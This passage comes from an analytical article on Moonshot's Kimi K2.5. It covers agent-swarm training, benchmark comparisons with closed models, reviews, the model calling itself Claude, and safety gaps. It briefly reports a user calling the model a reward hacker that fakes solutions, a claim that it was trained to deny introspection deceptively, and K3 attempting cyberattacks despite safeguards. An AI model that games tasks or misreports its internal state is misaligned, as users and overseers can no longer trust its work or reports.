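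Moonshot's comparison of the swarm with a single agent also doesn't show how much PARL contributed, because Moonshot did not report how well K2.5 orchestrates subagents without that training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, compared trained and untrained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. On WideSearch, the untrained model scored 20.1 alone and 31.2 when it could delegate to subagents. Reinforcement learning raised the multi-agent score to 40.0, while a version trained to work alone reached 28.1. About half of the rise from 20.1 to 40.0 therefore came from simply having subagents, though the proportion may be quite different in K2.5.

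Xu and colleagues trained the lead agent and the subagents together, giving them all the same credit for the final answer. This worked, although Moonshot rejected the approach as unstable. Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether to train the agents together, using BrowseComp and a 124-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples how to delegate.

| Training method | Accuracy | Critical steps per question |
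|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5 | 403 |
| Then RL on the main agent, subagents frozen | 70.4 | 422 |
| Then RL on all agents, shared credit | 71.0 | 323 |
| Then RL on all agents, credit adjusted by report quality | 73.5 | 244 |

With the subagents frozen, the model did slightly worse than with no reinforcement learning. Sharing credit equally did little better, which supports Moonshot's worry about rewarding every agent for the same outcome. Wu and colleagues' own method performed best. It uses a separate model to judge each subagent's report, which avoids penalizing a helpful report when the final answer is wrong or rewarding a harmful one when the answer is correct.

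This is evidence against freezing subagents as a general method, but it is not a replication of PARL. Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, whereas Moonshot also used the two temporary bonuses and a limit on critical steps. They do identify a plausible weakness in Moonshot's design. An orchestrator trained with old, frozen subagents may not suit the newer ones it works with after release.

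Their paper also compares several models on BrowseComp with and without a swarm. Using a swarm raised the scores of two other strong models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 67.4 to 75.3 and Qwen3.8-Max from 63.2 to 72.3, but the 124-billion-parameter model, which had not yet received any of the training described above, fell from 59.0 to 58.0. The saving from parallel work was modest, as the total number of steps was 1.4 to 1.7 times the number taken in sequence. BrowseComp questions probably offer less to divide than WideSearch tables do, because they often require one finding before the next search can begin.

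### What users found

Early users liked the swarm for broad research. Moonshot showcased it with a request for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches, for which K2.5 created 100 subagents. One user, Simon Smith, wrote that "the benchmarks don't lie" and wondered how Moonshot had got ahead of the large American companies with something so easy to use. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), quotes Smith's post and a more mixed report from Sergey Alexashenko.

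Alexashenko asked the swarm to compile a spreadsheet. It seemed to get about 800 cells right, though in a "horrible format", and he found later edits "basically impossible". The orchestrator had divided the work by rows, so each subagent filled in every column for its own items, using slightly different definitions of the columns. Such differences can make rows useless for comparison even if each cell is accurate.

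The fault follows from the design, because subagents cannot see one another's work and share a definition only if the orchestrator writes it into every assignment. Dividing the table by columns would have kept the definitions consistent, but several subagents would have had to research the same items. Mowshowitz adds that spreadsheets are fiddly for agents in general and that the prompt is often the cause. Moonshot presents the subagents' independence as an advantage because it avoids groupthink. Independence suits a request such as having several imaginary experts criticise a business plan, but not one that needs a common standard. Moonshot described the swarm as an early research preview and planned to let subagents communicate directly.

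In a smaller test of planning, Willison asked K2.5 to break a programming project into ten tasks for parallel coding agents. The tasks were realistic, and K2.5 identified which ones depended on others. He did not have agents carry out the plan.

### The swarm in K2.6

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A full swarm now averages about 13 steps per subagent, down from 15 in K2.5, so the larger swarm suits more subtasks rather than longer ones. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still gives a maximum speed-up of 4.5 times.

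K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, a preview feature in which the orchestrator can direct agents that run on other models and devices, and can work with people. According to Moonshot AI, the orchestrator detects when an agent fails or stalls and reassigns its work.

On BrowseComp, K2.6 scores 83.2 as a single agent with discard-all and 86.3 as a swarm. This 3.1-point gain is about the same as K2.5's 3.5-point gain, even though the K2.6 swarm can be three times as large. Moonshot reports no WideSearch score for the K2.6 swarm. As a single agent with hide-tool-result, K2.6 scores 80.8 on that test, higher than the 79.0 that K2.5 reached with a swarm.

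## How close Kimi K2.5 came to the closed models

K2.5 beat the closed models on a few tests but trailed the best of them by four points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests. A model is less likely to top such an index by being good at one thing, but an index point has no plain meaning outside the index. The gap can also be measured in time, as the number of months since the best closed model was only as good as the best open-weight model is today. By a strict count, K2.5 was nearly six months behind.

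### Moonshot's text and coding results

The Kimi Team compared K2.5 with three closed models on a long list of tests. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic fields, and SimpleQA Verified tests how well a model recalls facts. In SWE-Bench Verified the model fixes real software bugs, in Terminal-Bench 2.0 it completes tasks on the command line, and in DeepSearchQA it researches questions on the web.

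| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.1 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.6 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 36.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 | 72.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
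| DeepSearchQA | 77.1 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 63.2 |

K2.5 leads all the closed models on only one of Moonshot's 19 published reasoning and coding results, Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Without tools, it comes last of the four models. Tools add 20 points to its score but only 8 to 12 to the others'. K2.5 is worse than the closed models at recalling facts, with barely half of Gemini's score on SimpleQA Verified. But it is very good at looking things up, and it also leads on DeepSearchQA and two other search tests.

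K2.5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, however, comes from comparing scores obtained with different tools and settings. Moonshot took the closed models' scores from public sources. It ran K2.5 with its own search, browsing and code tools, along with hide-tool-result context management. It also told K2.5 that the problem was very difficult and that it must use tools. A closed model with the same setup might have scored higher than its published figure.

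On SWE-Bench Verified, K2.5 is 4.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, or about 20 of the test's 500 bugs. Moonshot ran the test in its own coding framework, which gives the model six simple tools, mostly for running commands and editing files, and instructions tailored to this kind of work. Such choices can change a score by more than 4 points. On the multilingual version of the test, Cursor scored K2.5 almost 8 points lower than Moonshot did. But K2.5 also trails Claude on the two other SWE-Bench tests and on Terminal-Bench, so the setup probably doesn't explain the whole difference. K2.5 beats Claude on contest-style programming problems, scoring 85.0 to Claude's 82.2 on LiveCodeBench.

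The Terminal-Bench score may slightly understate K2.5's ability. Moonshot ran the test with thinking turned off because the standard framework was incompatible with how K2.5 manages context in thinking mode. The loss is probably small, since K2.5 also got its best SWE-Bench scores without thinking.

At least one of Moonshot's figures for the closed models is hard to believe. On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, Moonshot measured 8.6 for GPT-5.2, far below the 42.9 it cites for Operator, an older OpenAI agent. The published 66.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore a better comparison for K2.5's 63.3.

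### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis scored K2.5 at 47 on its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Shortly before K2.5's release, GPT-5.2 had 51 on the same version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 42. K2.5 narrowed the gap between the best open-weight model and GPT-5.2 from nine points to four. It also cost far less to run than Claude or GPT-5.2.

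The component tests show the same strengths and weaknesses as Moonshot's results. In GDPval-AA, models use a web browser and a command line to do office work such as preparing presentations. Artificial Analysis found K2.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. K2.5 was weaker on factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience lets models decline to answer and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which penalizes guessing. K2.5 scored −11, against +13 for Gemini 3 Pro, +10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −4 for GPT-5.2.

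The gap was much wider on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. K2.5 scored 46 per cent, only 3 points more than K2 Thinking, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64, Gemini 3 Pro 70 and GPT-5.2 72. Mowshowitz, who reports these scores in his review, considers them "very telling". Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, so an unusual one may better show how far a model's skill carries over to new problems. The research group Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. Still, WeirdML is a single test of one kind of programming.

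Some early outside scores may also be too low because the testers configured the model incorrectly. Mowshowitz notes that this mistake can make an open-weight model perform much worse, and that it is common enough to make early tests hard to trust.

### The gap in months

Artificial Analysis described K2.5 as "now closer than ever to the frontier", but Epoch AI's figures, which go back further, don't support this. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, and its points aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's. On this index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B had already matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024.

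In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a margin of error from one month to five. For January to May 2026, the period that began with K2.5, it estimated a lag of four months. The increase is well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI used somewhat different methods for the two estimates, so they are not evidence that the gap grew or shrank.

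For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The test is lenient towards open-weight models, because Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5 per cent of them. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months.

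K2.5 scored 148.2 on this index, above OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but below GPT-5, which came out that August and scored 150.0. By the stricter rule, K2.5 was therefore nearly six months behind at release. It scored less than 2 points below Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 points below GPT-5.2, though the uncertainty is large, with Epoch AI's range for K2.5 running from 145 to almost 155.

K2.5 narrowed the gap to the closed models only briefly. DeepSeek V3.2, a leading open-weight model from December 2025, was 7.3 points behind GPT-5.2, and K2.5 narrowed that gap by almost 2 points. Nine days after K2.5's release, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which left K2.5 7.7 points behind the better of the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro widened the gap to 8.4 points two weeks later. Most people write about an open-weight model when it is released, which is when it looks closest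 to the frontier.

Moonshot seems to have come this close with much less computation than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took about an eleventh as many operations as training GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Epoch AI also warns that the true lag may be longer than it estimates, because the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

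### Later Kimi models

Moonshot's next three models each scored about three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. The index changed several times during the year, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Release | Score | Best closed model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 47 | 51 (GPT-5.2) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 54 | 57 (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tied) |
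| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 55 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis, the July figures from its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the October figures from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). K3.1 Pro's lower score does not mean that it is worse than K3, which itself scores only 44 on the October version of the index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

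These leads and lags were as short-lived as K2.5's. GPT-5.5 came out three days after K2.6 and scored 60, which doubled the gap to six points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot released those weights in early November. A month later the model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same article's headline finding, that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model, sounds much more favourable. Both can be true if closed models gain many points in three months.

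Moonshot's newer models have also lost some of K2.5's price advantage. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2.5, and its output tokens cost $15 per million at launch, five times K2.5's price. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated an average cost of $0.94 per task for K3, slightly less than the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. Moonshot then cut the output price to $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro.

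### What reviewers made of K2.5

Mowshowitz called K2.5 a solid model and excellent for its price, and he recommended it to people who wanted to run an agent but couldn't afford Claude Opus 4.5. He also noticed that Moonshot's supporters kept comparing it with Claude, which suggests that Claude was the better model.

Some of the users he quotes were much more enthusiastic. Jiayuan Zhang tested K2.5 for a day, mostly on coding, and thought it could do almost 90 per cent of what Claude Opus 4.5 could, but could not say what the other 10 per cent was. Eleanor Berger at first found it less polished than the best closed models. After another day of coding and agent work, she decided her first comment had been too muted and she would be "absolutely fine" with K2.5 as her only model. Nathan Labenz gave it a scanned document to transcribe, a task on which he had previously seen a massive gap between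 American and Chinese models. K2.5 did as well as Gemini 3 and slightly worse than Claude.

Other users were unimpressed with Kimi K2.5. Typebulb found its code wordy and said that Claude and Gemini got the same task right the first time. Medo42, who tested the thinking mode without tools on problems, wrote that it "feels a year behind frontier". Another user, Chaitin's goose, tried it on mathematics and called it "a master reward hacker", meaning that it finds ways to appear to solve a problem without solving it.

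These impressions come from a handful of people and partly reflect what each person tried. Berger particularly praised Kimi K2.5's use of tools, while Medo42 complained about its work without them. The benchmarks show a similar difference between results with and without tools.

### The model that called itself Claude

Several users found that K2.5 sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Enrico, a developer at big-AGI, got this answer when he asked the model who it was without a system prompt (instructions that normally include the model's name). Another user, Moon, found that it could identify itself as Kimi, an early GPT model or Claude, and that it usually repeated whichever name it gave first. Mowshowitz doesn't think training on Claude's outputs is shameful, but he noted that K2.5 needed a system prompt to avoid the mistake, and that even a system prompt did not always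 prevent it.

Many users took the answers as proof of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. One, armistice, was certain that Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Opus 4.5, and felt that K2.5's personality was worse than the first K2's. The answers suggest that K2.5's training data contained text in which an AI assistant calls itself Claude, but they can't show how that text got there. Moonshot may have collected Claude's answers deliberately, but by 2025 people had also posted many conversations with Claude online, and some of these could easily have ended up in K2.5's pretraining data. K2.5 also claimed to be GPT, which ordinary web text explains at least as well as distillation from a single model does.

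The Kimi Team wrote that the example responses in its fine-tuning data came from K2, K2 Thinking and Moonshot's own specialised models, with some human annotation. Its account of this data does not mention Claude, but K2.5 could still have picked up some of Claude's habits indirectly if K2 Thinking had learned from Claude. Henk Poley, citing a comparison of writing styles by the benchmark EQ-Bench, said that K2 Thinking resembled two earlier Claude models, while K2.5 was closer to Grok and GLM-4.7. But a similar style is weak evidence of where a model's abilities come from.

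A developer that depends on copying closed models may find it hard to overtake them. Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and export controls, argued that people should find out how companies like Moonshot follow so quickly. His possible explanations included distillation, the spread of algorithms, purchased training environments and misleading claims about performance. The name a model gives for itself isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

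K2.5's other statements about itself deserve the same caution. Skylar DeTure, who ranks models on welfare, placed it last of 104 because it denied being able to introspect in 39 of 40 trials. K2 Thinking did so in 21 and GPT-5.2 in 3. DeTure concluded that Moonshot had trained K2.5 to deceive people about its internal state, and Mowshowitz called the result a troubling sign. The change from K2 Thinking is large, but training could produce such denials without anyone intending to deceive, and people disagree about whether the denials are false.

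### Safety

Mowshowitz's harshest criticism was that Moonshot offered "zero talk of any strategy on catastrophic or existential risks". The technical report supports him, as it has no safety section. The criteria it lists for the models that graded K2.5's open-ended answers include helpfulness, good-looking results and strict obedience to instructions, but not refusing dangerous requests. It also presents K2.5's score of 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws in real software, purely as a strength. That score is slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's and about 9 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's.

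The omission is more serious for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since Moonshot can't monitor private copies or take them back. Mowshowitz said that Moonshot, by making agent swarms a central feature, undermined the argument that open models are safe because few people push them to their limits. He expected an incident eventually, and admitted that he would not have predicted getting this far without one.

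He then suggests, more as a hope than a conclusion, that the lack of both safeguards and incidents means K2.5's abilities are limited. He reasons that people would not dare to be this relaxed about it if it were so capable. This argument is weak because people can be relaxed about a risk they have not looked into, and a lack of known incidents soon after release is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. K2.5's CyberGym score also does not suggest that it was far less capable than the closed models at cybersecurity.

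The British and American governments' AI testing bodies found that K3 was well below the leading models at cyberattacks, but that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting them (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). With its next model, Moonshot measured the ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).
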